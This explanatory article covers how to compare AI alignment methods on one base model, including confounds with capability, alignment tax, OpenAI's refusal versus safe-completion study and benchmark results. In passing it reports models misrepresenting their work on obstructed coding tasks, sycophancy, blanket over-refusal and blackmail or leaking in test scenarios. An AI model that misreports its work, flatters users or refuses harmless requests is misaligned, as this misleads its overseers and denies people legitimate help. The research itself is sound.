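# Comparing alignment methods on the same base model

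## What holding the base model fixed does and does not isolate

Developers first pretrain a large language model by training a neural network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text, which gives it broad knowledge and skill. The result, called a base model, continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, turns it into an assistant. Most alignment methods, which developers use to make a model behave as they intend and avoid harm, are part of post-training.

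To compare alignment methods, researchers can apply a different method to each of several copies of one base model and give every copy the same tests. Each copy is an arm of the experiment, as in a medical trial. The arms share their architecture, size and pretraining, so any difference between them must come from something that happened after pretraining. The cause may not be the method, and much of the work of interpreting such experiments is finding out what else differed.

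The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. In preference training, a person or another model marks one of two answers to a prompt as better, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict these judgements. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model in small steps towards higher scores. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) saves memory by dropping one of PPO's auxiliary networks and grading several answers to the same prompt against one another. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from stored pairs of answers, without a reward model or newly generated answers, and a setting called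 β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Reinforcement learning can also use other sources of reward, such as a program that checks mathematical answers.

Steering changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights, by adding a vector to its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) while it runs. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tries three ways of doing this on Llama-3.3-70B and measures honesty by testing whether the model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. The model answered honestly 53.6% of the time without steering, and 81.2%, 77.1% and 75.5% of the time with the three methods. Because the weights were the same throughout, the improvement cannot be explained by a larger or more knowledgeable model.

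### Why finished models are the wrong thing to compare

Safety leaderboards usually rank finished models, whose scores combine the effects of the base model and post-training. The following example is invented, with safety scores out of 100.

| Base model | Safety before | Method | Effect | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25 | X | +10 | 35 |
| Large | 35 | Y | +4 | 39 |

X improved its base model by six points more than Y did, but Y leads the leaderboard by four points because it was applied to a larger model that started ten points ahead. Anyone who chooses Y because of its ranking is choosing the method with the smaller measured effect.

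The example also doesn't show that X is the right method for the large model, because nobody in it has tried X there. X might add ten points again and bring the large model to 45, or it might add only one if the large model already does most of what X teaches. The missing runs are X on the large base and Y on the small one. An experiment that compares both methods on the same base supplies the missing run for that base, but its result may not hold for another. Some comparisons find ranking reversals, in which a different method comes out ahead at a different model size.

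All this matters in practice only if general ability moves safety scores by a lot. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked this on the models of the time. Their title is a name for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, ranging from school arithmetic to medical questions, and arranged them in a matrix B with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to mean 0 and variance 1, so that no benchmark counted for more merely because its scores were more spread out. Principal component analysis then found the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most, the first principal component or PC1. Multiplying the two gives each model a single number:

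capability score of model i = (B · PC1)ᵢ

Mixtral 8x22B Instruct scored 4.85 on this scale and Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56. The component explained 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' benchmark results, and 78.3% in a separate analysis of 27 base models, so a single number is a fair proxy for general ability.

The last step was to rank the models by capability score, rank them again by each safety benchmark, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which uses a language model to grade answers to 80 multi-turn questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, so MT-Bench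 ranked the models much as another capability benchmark would.

Both of those benchmarks reward answers that people or model graders like, which is a narrow notion of alignment. Across the wider set, about half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A test of ethical knowledge correlated at 82.2%, but resistance to three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) correlated at between −28% and −43%. On the sycophancy benchmark, which tests whether a model repeats a user's preferred answer back, the correlation was −66.8%, meaning that more capable models were more sycophantic. Where the correlation is negative, a leaderboard can instead make a good method look poor because it was applied to a strong base model.

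These correlations do not establish that capability causes the scores. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the forum post that accompanied the study, objected that more capable models also tend to be newer, and that newer models have probably had more safety work. One of the study's authors agreed that the figures are not causal and depend on the choice of models and benchmarks, and thought the method made most sense within a single class or even family of models. The objection is another reason to hold the base model fixed when comparing alignment methods. Otherwise, someone reading a leaderboard would credit a newer model's higher score to the method its developer used last, whether the gain came from capability or from accumulated safety work.

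The 2024 figures describe models that are several generations old. Later work supports the general warning but changes many of the particulars. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more closely with capability tests than with one another. The pattern held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. Refusal of harmful requests and over-refusal, the rejection of harmless ones, were exceptions. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), the source of the honesty test in the steering experiment, reports that training compute correlated at 87.3% with factual accuracy across 27 models and at −59.9% with honesty.

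Other recent results are also mixed. On *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests computer-use agents on long tasks, models that followed instructions better generally behaved more safely. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. The relation may also depend on which models are included. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) correlated a measure of static knowledge with how reliably models avoided blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios. The correlation was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across 40, but the intervals were too wide to be sure that the relation had changed.

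These results make correcting the leaderboard for capability look unpromising, because there is no stable number to correct by. Matching models on capability also leaves other differences between them. In the sample that Wang and colleagues studied, models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety from one developer to the next. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found that higher accuracy on a knowledge test went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47). After the analysis subtracted each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03. Nearly all of the apparent link therefore reflected differences between whole models or whole languages, which differ in more than ability.

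### A fixed start does not fix capability

Ren and colleagues give an example of a measure that works on one model and fails across many. The Brier score measures how far a model's stated probabilities fall from what turns out to be true, and it splits into two terms:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement term

The Brier score combines calibration error with a refinement term. Calibration error is low when, for example, answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The refinement term shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, whatever its calibration. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, so ranking models by it mostly ranks them by accuracy. A measure of calibration error alone correlated with accuracy at only 20.1%. Researchers can still use the Brier score to compare calibration techniques on one model, because the refinement term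 stays roughly the same.

The arms of an experiment start with equal capability but may not finish with it. If one method reduces the model's accuracy, the refinement term of the Brier score changes, and the score again mixes calibration with capability. The same problem affects any safety test on which more capable models do better. Experiments therefore have to measure capability after training, as an outcome, rather than assume that a shared base model keeps it equal.

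Ren and colleagues are sceptical of holding the model constant for a different reason. They regard it as a weak norm that later researchers drop once a benchmark becomes popular and a bigger model offers an easy way to raise the score. They prefer tests whose design controls for capability. Their worry is about what happens to a benchmark over years of competition, so it does not count against a particular experiment that did hold the model constant.

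### Safety change, alignment tax and the reference model

Two quantities describe what a method did. Write S for a safety score and C for a capability score, both with higher as better:

safety change = S(treated) − S(reference)

alignment tax = C(reference) − C(treated)

The treated model is the arm being evaluated, and the reference is the model it is compared with. A positive tax is a loss of capability, and a negative tax is a gain. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two subtractions, with C as the unweighted average of several benchmarks, each scored from 0 to 1. Its alignment score is the share of held-out answer pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. This score is a good measure of whether preference training worked, but a rather indirect measure of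 safety.

"Alignment tax" has a wider meaning elsewhere. Wiktionary traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *alignment tax* page includes developer time and extra compute as well as lost performance. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI, separated performance taxes from development taxes (researcher time, compute, payment for human feedback) and time-to-deployment taxes. The formula above covers only performance taxes, so a method with no tax by that measure may still be slow and expensive to apply.

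Leike measures performance against "an unaligned baseline", which could mean at least two things: the raw pretrained model, or the same model after all post-training except the safety part. Whether safety training appears to reduce capability can depend on which one is used. In an invented example, the raw model scores 40 on a capability suite, the model with everything but safety training scores 60, and arms X and Y score 57 and 55. Both arms score higher than the first baseline and lower than the second.

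| Reference | C(reference) | Tax of X | Tax of Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pretrained model | 40 | −17 | −15 | 2 |
| Post-trained without the safety part | 60 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Both methods appear to improve test scores when compared with the raw model, because the raw model lacks the instruction training that helps a model do well on tests. They lower scores relative to the second reference, a model given the same post-training without the safety part. Only this second comparison separates the loss from safety training from the benefits of the rest of post-training. The second reference is also harder to obtain, because somebody has to run the whole of post-training again, and only the developer can do that for a commercial model.

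The last column does not change, and it never will:

tax(Y) − tax(X) = [C(reference) − C(Y)] − [C(reference) − C(X)] = C(X) − C(Y)

The reference cancels when one method's tax is subtracted from the other's, and it cancels from the difference between their safety changes in the same way. Researchers who only want to know which of two methods has the smaller tax therefore don't need to settle the argument about baselines. The cancellation applies to differences but not to ratios. Y's tax is two thirds larger than X's when measured against the second reference, but that comparison has no sensible meaning when measured against the raw model. Both methods must also share a reference and a set of capability tests. Subtracting a tax in one paper from a tax in another brings back the difference between their references.

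An aligned model can score better or worse than its base model, depending on the test. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), which compares 120 pairs of base and aligned models from the same providers, cites evidence that base models beat their aligned versions on reasoning benchmarks, and that alignment worsens calibration and narrows the range of a model's outputs. Ren and colleagues likewise found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. Because the two models in each pair differ by all of post-training, comparing them measures its combined effect and cannot show which part caused a decline.

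### When the starting point is already aligned

Many open experiments do not begin from a raw base model. They begin from a checkpoint (a saved version of a model) with "Instruct" or "Chat" in its name, which its developer has already put through post-training, commonly including SFT, preference training and some training to refuse harmful requests. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the alignment tax against the pretrained model, but they run their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. The full tax would be a sum:

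C(pretrained) − C(final) = [C(pretrained) − C(instruct)] + [C(instruct) − C(final)]

An experiment that starts from the instruct model measures only the second bracket, so it misses any gains or losses from the developer's own alignment training, which are in the first.

Safety comparisons have a similar problem. A checkpoint that already refuses most harmful requests has little room for improvement, so a strong method and a weak one may look alike. The experiment measures the effect of additional alignment training. This is useful for anyone who plans to adapt a released model, but it is a poor guide to what the same method would do as a base model's first safety training.

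The comparison between arms is still fair, because every arm starts from a model with the same history. Sun and colleagues ran SFT followed by DPO, with and without a technique that removes from each safety update the part most likely to disturb general skills. The technique raised the average gain across their tests from 33.98% to 42.74% on the Qwen model (about 9 points) and from 19.74% to 32.98% on the Llama model (about 13 points). The two starting models differ in size, pretraining and earlier alignment, and two cases are not enough to tell which of these differences explains why the technique helped Llama more.

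Labels do not reliably show where an experiment started. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reports that Speciale, a specialised version of DeepSeek-V3.2, was more vulnerable than "the base" on several measures. Here "the base" means the ordinary version of DeepSeek-V3.2, which is already a finished model.

### What can still differ between the arms

Holding the base model fixed does not separate the effect of an algorithm from the effect of its training data. An arm labelled "DPO" tests DPO together with a particular set of preference pairs. Kim and colleagues kept the algorithm fixed and varied the pairs. One of the features they sorted by was how much more probable, per token, the preferred answer was than the rejected one under the starting model. They argue that if the model already strongly favours the preferred answer, further training teaches it little but still shifts its weights, and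 that if it strongly favours the rejected answer, reversing that preference takes a large shift. Training on the group of pairs with the lowest risk by this measure reduced general capability by 0.08 points, while training on a higher-risk group reduced it by 0.84. Both groups improved alignment by 3.33 points. A tenfold difference in capability loss, with the same algorithm and the same alignment gain, is easily large enough to outweigh a difference between algorithms in a study that trains each one on its own data.

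Alignment methods trained on the same number of prompts can still use different amounts of compute. PPO writes and scores new answers throughout training, while DPO reads stored pairs. An experiment can seldom equalise both data and compute, so the choice depends on its purpose. A developer with a fixed budget wants equal compute, while a researcher asking what a model can learn from a given set of human judgements wants equal data.

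Tuning effort is harder to see from outside. Every method has settings, such as the learning rate or DPO's β, and if a team tries forty settings for its own method and one for the rival, its results partly reflect the extra tuning. Sun and colleagues list optimizer settings among the possible causes of alignment tax, along with data curation and the calibration of refusals, and attribute only part of the tax to the mechanism they study. The strength at which a method is applied is also a setting. Applying a method more strongly often increases both safety and the alignment tax, so some studies plot a trade-off curve for each method instead of a single point.

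The seed, which fixes the random choices in a training run, can also change the result. With one run per method, researchers can't distinguish a small effect from the effect of the seed. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

The choice of tests may matter most, since it defines what "safer" means. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranks twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks and finds the rankings practically unrelated, with a Kendall's W of 0.10 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). Those were finished models from different sources, so models trained from a single base might be ranked more consistently. Still, a researcher who runs one of the four benchmarks has little reason to expect the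 same winner from the other three. The scoring method also affects the results. Desai and colleagues found that using a language model as judge made two benchmarks more alike than sharing a subject did. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 81% test only for risks their designers specified in advance, and that 79% reduce safety to pass or fail, which treats trivial and grave lapses alike.

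A method can also raise a single safety score by making the model worse. On R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents at work, Wang and colleagues calculated that answering "unsafe" every time scores 0.690 on the headline metric, higher than five of the 21 real models scored. Refusal tests have the same weakness. Desai and colleagues found that models which score well on refusing harmful requests tend to score badly on accepting harmless ones. If a method taught the model to refuse nearly everything, a test of harmful requests would show a large safety change, and a capability suite made up of multiple-choice science questions might show no loss. Only a test that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous would reveal the problem.

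## OpenAI's matched pair: refusal training against safe-completion training

OpenAI changed its safety training in 2025, partly to reduce needless refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) compares the old method with the new one on two pairs of models. The first pair is controlled, so only the safety training is meant to differ. The second is two commercial products that differ in many ways.

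Refusal training, the older method, teaches a model to answer a request in full if it looks acceptable and to decline if it looks harmful. The decision therefore depends heavily on wording. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model (one that writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers), received two requests for the same hazardous technical details. It refused the more suspiciously worded request and answered the other in full. The problem is worst for dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose and are common in biology and computer security.

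Safe-completion training focuses on the safety of the answer rather than the request, and teaches the model to help as far as the safety policy allows. It begins with SFT, which follows a procedure from deliberative alignment, an earlier OpenAI method that teaches models to reason about a written policy. A reasoning model receives a prompt and the policy, then writes its reasoning and an answer. A second model filters out unsafe answers, and the model in training learns to reproduce the remaining examples without seeing the policy. Each example answer is a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests safer alternatives.

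Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. Severe violations of the policy score s = 0, and borderline ones score somewhere in between. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a useful alternative. The scores below are invented, for five possible answers to one dual-use request.

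| Answer | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly general, with some borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| General guidance only | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Adding the two scores would give the full answer 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, which is almost a tie. Multiplying them gives the full answer 0 and still rewards responses that are better than a bare refusal.

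However, the borderline answer narrowly earns the highest reward. An answer with safety s and helpfulness h beats a fully safe answer with helpfulness h₀ whenever h is greater than h₀/s, which here is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as maximising helpfulness within the limits of the policy, but when the two scores are multiplied, extra helpfulness can outweigh a small violation. How often that happened in training depends on the reward models' scores, which the paper does not publish.

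OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The old policy required the model to refuse prompts that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new policy bases the decision on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The model may now give general overviews, but it should still refuse a user who states a clear intent to do harm.

### What each pair holds constant

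The two models in the controlled pair were trained with a set-up like that of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. One received refusal training and the other safe-completion training. Their architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and the rest of their post-training were the same.

The production pair is o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. They also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI also trained the newer model with penalties for sycophancy and rewards for admitting that it could not complete impossible tasks, and worked on reducing its factual errors. GPT-5 Thinking misrepresented its work in 17% of a set of obstructed coding tasks, compared with 47% for o3.

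Yuan and colleagues ran the same tests on both pairs of models. They drew about 9,000 safety-related prompts from anonymised ChatGPT traffic, two thirds of them about illicit activity, and collected four answers to each prompt from every model. A reasoning model classified the prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious. It erred towards caution, so it labelled some arguably dual-use prompts malicious. Automated graders then marked each answer safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy and scored the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. A separate set of 620 prompts covered dangerous biology and included some harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones, to detect over-refusal.

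To check the automated graders, three to five people reviewed each of 2,000 prompts on illicit topics. They saw the two answers side by side in random order, without the model names or the policy. They rated each answer's safety from 0 to 3, with 2 or more counting as safe, and chose the more helpful answer.

### Results in the two pairs

| Human review | Refusal arm | Safe-completion arm | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
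|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Mean safety rating (0 to 3) | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. The controlled pair differs much more in helpfulness than in safety. The safety difference is statistically significant but small, and Yuan and colleagues describe the pair as matched on safety.

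According to the automated grades, safe-completion training in the controlled pair improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. On the biology prompts, safety was equal and helpfulness rose by about half a point. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 in every class, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

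Only the controlled pair supports the causal conclusion that replacing one safety-training package with the other made this model more helpful on risky requests without making it less safe overall. In the production pair, GPT-5's better results could come from the new safety training or from its greater ability. The controlled result makes the safety-training explanation more credible, since changing the safety training alone produced a helpfulness gap of 0.23, almost the same as the 0.24 gap between the production models.

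The gap in mean safety rating, however, is about twice as large in the production pair (0.13 versus 0.06). Yuan and colleagues suggest that safe-completion suits stronger models especially well. That may be right, but GPT-5's other improvements would produce the same pattern. A GPT-5 with refusal training would help separate the two explanations, but they report no such model.

OpenAI's public claims rely on the weaker comparison, between finished models. The charts in its summary for general readers, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, show only o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI says GPT-5's faster, non-reasoning model scored better than GPT-4o on illicit requests because of safe-completion. The same model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. Other changes to the model may explain either result. The safe-completions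 section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still compares the new model with its finished predecessors.

The controlled pair also has a weakness, because Yuan and colleagues report only one trained model per arm. Their error bars reflect variation among the graded answers, but not variation from retraining with new seeds. This matters little for the helpfulness gap of 0.23 but more for the safety gap of 0.03.

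### The regression on malicious illicit requests

The safe-completion arm produced somewhat more unsafe answers than the refusal arm in one category, malicious requests about illicit activity. Yuan and colleagues mention this in a footnote and argue that the additional failures are probably less serious.

Yuan and colleagues' evidence comes from a grader that rated the harmfulness of answers without seeing OpenAI's policy. In all three classes of intent, a smaller share of the safe-completion arm's unsafe answers were moderately or severely harmful. That share can fall without any drop in the number of serious failures. If one arm gives 10 severe answers out of 20 unsafe ones and another gives 10 out of 40, the share of severe answers falls from 50% to 25%. In an appendix, Yuan and colleagues calculate the shares out of all answers, safe and unsafe, and still find a shift towards milder harm.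 They do not break that analysis down by category, so it supports their explanation of the illicit regression only indirectly.

The reward formula gives some reason to believe them. It multiplies helpfulness by safety, so a severe violation earns no reward, but a mild one can still raise the reward if it makes the answer helpful enough. A model trained this way might well commit a few more small violations and fewer large ones.

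The production models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, show the same shift on the biology prompts, though they differ in more than their safety training. Among unsafe answers, 42.7% of o3's were of moderate or high severity, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

### Three changes in one arm

The safe-completion arm differs from the refusal arm in its example answers, its reward and the policy behind both. Yuan and colleagues trained two of the eight possible combinations of old and new versions of these three components. Their experiment supports adopting all three changes together, but it cannot show which of them caused the improvement.

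The example answers alone might explain much of the largest gain. On the helpfulness scale, a bare refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2, and useful alternatives score 3. A model that still refused every malicious request, but learned from its examples to add advice or alternatives, would gain one or two points. A model trained on the new examples with the old reward would show how much of the improvement comes from adding such help to refusals.

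The policy revision may also have affected the measurement. Yuan and colleagues do not state which version of the policy the refusal arm learned or which version the grader applied. If the refusal arm learned the old rules and the grader applied the new ones, the safe-completion arm had the advantage of training on the grader's rules. The human reviewers saw neither version and still rated the safe-completion arm slightly safer, so a mismatch in rules cannot fully explain that arm's better safety results.

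The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) provides some separate evidence about the reward. The Qwen team ran reinforcement learning twice on Qwen3-4B, which had already been post-trained, and changed only the reward. In one run, a safe answer earned 1 and anything else earned 0. In the other, the reward was a helpfulness score, with penalties for both unsafe answers and refusals.

| Qwen3-4B, reasoning switched off | Safe, first grader | Safe, second grader | Refusal rate |
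|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Safety-only reward | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Combined reward | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

Changing the reward was enough to turn a model that refused almost everything into one that refused very little, though safety fell by either 2 or 13 points, depending on the grader. The size of this effect doesn't generalize to OpenAI's experiment, because OpenAI's refusal training, unlike the safety-only reward, also taught the model to comply with acceptable requests.

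Later work also raises doubts about one of the three answer types, the general answer. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 finished models on benign, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks. On dual-use prompts, answers that stayed on the requested topic but kept to general terms were unsafe 58% of the time, compared with 52% for direct answers and 19% for answers that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that. The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's policy explicitly permits general overviews, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as unsafe. Still, the result suggests that redirection may contribute more to safety than vagueness does, a question that separate arms could also answer.

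### The bias from scoring only safe answers

A subtler problem is that the automated helpfulness scores for the two arms are averaged over different sets of answers. Yuan and colleagues include only answers graded safe, to avoid giving credit for help with something harmful, but the training affects which answers are safe.

Suppose both arms answer 100 dual-use prompts, 80 easy and 20 hard. On the easy ones, both give safe answers that score 3.5. On the hard ones, the refusal arm complies fully and unsafely, while the safe-completion arm gives cautious, safe answers that score 2. There are at least three ways to score these results.

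| Scoring rule | Refusal arm | Safe-completion arm |
|---|---|---|
| Average over each arm's safe answers | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Unsafe answers count as 0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Only prompts that both arms answered safely | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Under the first rule, the safe-completion arm looks less helpful because it handled the hard prompts safely. The bias can also run the other way. If one arm gives bare refusals (score 1) to the 20 hard prompts and the other gives unsafe answers, the first averages 3.0 and the second averages 3.5 because its answers to those prompts were unsafe.

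Social scientists know this mistake well. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn against selecting data by anything the treatment could have changed. Coppock (2019) discusses a study that e-mailed election officials questions about voting, using different sender names. Officials answered 70.5% of e-mails from non-Latino white names and 64.8% of those from Latino names, and the researchers then compared how friendly the replies were. Because the name affected who replied, the two sets of replies came from different mixes of officials.

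The same difficulty arises in medical trials that measure quality of life when some patients die. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) discusses two remedies, which correspond to the last two rows of the table. One is a composite score that gives the worst outcome a fixed value. Uppaal and colleagues do this by scoring unsafe answers zero, which mixes safety and helpfulness in one number. The other is to compare only patients who would have survived under either treatment. Doctors cannot identify those patients, because each patient receives only one treatment. When researchers compare models, every prompt goes to both arms, so Yuan and colleagues could have compared helpfulness on the prompts where all eight answers, four from each arm, were safe.

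How much the bias matters depends on how many answers are missing. If a tenth of each arm's answers were unsafe, restoring them could move each average by at most 0.3 points (a tenth of the three-point range) and the difference between the arms by at most 0.6. On that assumption, the safe-completion arm would still be ahead on malicious prompts, where it gained more than one point, but its small gain on dual-use prompts could be an underestimate or an overestimate. The human comparisons avoid this problem because reviewers judged both answers to every prompt, whether or not they were safe. The safe-completion arm clearly won those comparisons, so they are better evidence that it is more helpful.

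### No general capability scores

Yuan and colleagues report no tests of mathematics, coding or general knowledge for either model in the controlled pair, so their experiment cannot show the alignment tax of safe-completion training or how it compares with that of refusal training.

Helpfulness on risky prompts is not a substitute for tests of general ability. With reasoning switched on, training with the combined reward in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* raised Qwen3-4B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of answers to open-ended requests, from 13.7% to 16.6%. Its accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 55.9% to 51.2%, compared with 53.1% under the safety-only reward. Its coding score fell from 48.4% to 47.5% with the combined reward and to 46.7% with the safety-only one.

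## Different training algorithms on one base model: which kinds of safety improve

The models in OpenAI's matched pair differed in their example answers, reward and policy. Researchers working with small open models can come closer to changing only the training algorithm, and they usually measure several kinds of safety.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, ran an early study of this sort on Llama-7B and three open models from the Pythia family, which share a common design and have 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They took about 100,000 examples from Anthropic's HH ("helpfulness and harmlessness") dataset, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. They ran SFT on the preferred answers, then trained the resulting checkpoint separately with PPO and DPO. For PPO they used a public reward model, trained on the same pairs, which picked the preferred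 answer in 69% of held-out cases.

| Kind of safety | Test | Average change from the base model | Training step mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Most toxic of five continuations of a sentence | Negligible | SFT raised it slightly, PPO and DPO lowered it |
| Stereotyping | Agreement with 1,152 stereotyped statements | Up 150% (worse) | SFT |
| Machine ethics | Failure to recognise 983 wrong actions as wrong | Down 31% (better) | SFT, then PPO and DPO |
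| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 multiple-choice questions | Down 25% (worse) | SFT |
| Privacy | Leaks of personal details the user asked it to protect | Up 12% (worse) | PPO and DPO |

The choice between PPO and DPO made little difference to these trends. On machine ethics, for example, the average failure rate fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and to 40.3% with DPO. Much of the change had already happened during the SFT stage that both methods shared.

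### Why general preferences help some kinds of safety and harm others

People who choose the better of two answers are not asked to check for stereotypes or leaked personal information, so training can reward answers that contain them. Li and colleagues suggest that the HH data, especially the helpfulness part, teaches models to go along with the user. A more agreeable model is more likely to endorse a stereotyped statement or give out a phone number when asked.

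Toxicity barely changed because two effects roughly cancelled. An automated classifier rated 5.7% of the preferred answers as highly toxic, so imitating them in SFT taught the model some toxic language. It rated 8.6% of the rejected answers as highly toxic, so PPO and DPO, which learn from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, taught the model to use less of it.

A tendency to agree may also explain part of the one clear improvement, in ethics. In the stereotyping test, the model is asked whether it agrees with a statement, and "yes" counts as biased. In the ethics test, it is asked whether an action is morally wrong, and "yes" is always correct because all 983 actions are wrong. A model that had only learned to say "yes" more often would do worse on stereotyping and better on ethics, the pattern Li and colleagues found. Adding innocent actions to the ethics test would have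 shown whether the models had become better at telling right from wrong.

Newer training methods also affect safety unevenly. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) examines reasoning models trained with GRPO, which typically rewards task success rather than trustworthiness. Toxicity on non-toxic prompts was 20.89%, compared with 13.46% for an ordinary instruction-tuned model. GRPO raised toxicity less than SFT did, but it caused the largest increase in stereotyping.

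### Four preference algorithms trained on safety data

General preference data did little for safety. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) added examples explicitly about safety and trained with PPO, DPO and two newer algorithms, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad rather than from pairs. ORPO adds a term to the SFT objective that makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

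Janiak and colleagues first trained LLaMA-7B, a 2023 base model, with SFT on ordinary instructions. They then trained that checkpoint separately with each algorithm on a mixture of general preferences and safety examples, where each safety example had one safe and one unsafe answer. They also tried best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 answers and PPO's reward model picks one, with no further training. A larger model judged the answers. It agreed with human reviewers 98.4% of the time on whether an answer to a harmful request was harmful. They then repeated the experiment on Qwen2, a newer model family, but left out PPO.

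The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that each arm answered harmfully. The first results column uses new prompts from the dataset used for safety training, and the other two use prompts from different datasets.

| Arm | Same dataset | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, SFT only | 19.5 | 58.1 | 91.3 |
| LLaMA-7B, best of 16 | 8.0 | 45.3 | 73.9 |
| LLaMA-7B, ORPO | 8.5 | 41.6 | 45.8 |
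| LLaMA-7B, KTO | 4.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 |
| LLaMA-7B, PPO | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.0 |
| LLaMA-7B, DPO | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2, ORPO | 10.8 | 47.6 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2, DPO | 7.3 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2, KTO | 1.7 | 16.9 | 15.8 |

On LLaMA-7B, the four algorithms score within 7 points of one another on test data drawn from the training dataset, but differ by up to 44 points on DataAdvisor. A test using only the first kind of data would have missed most of the difference.

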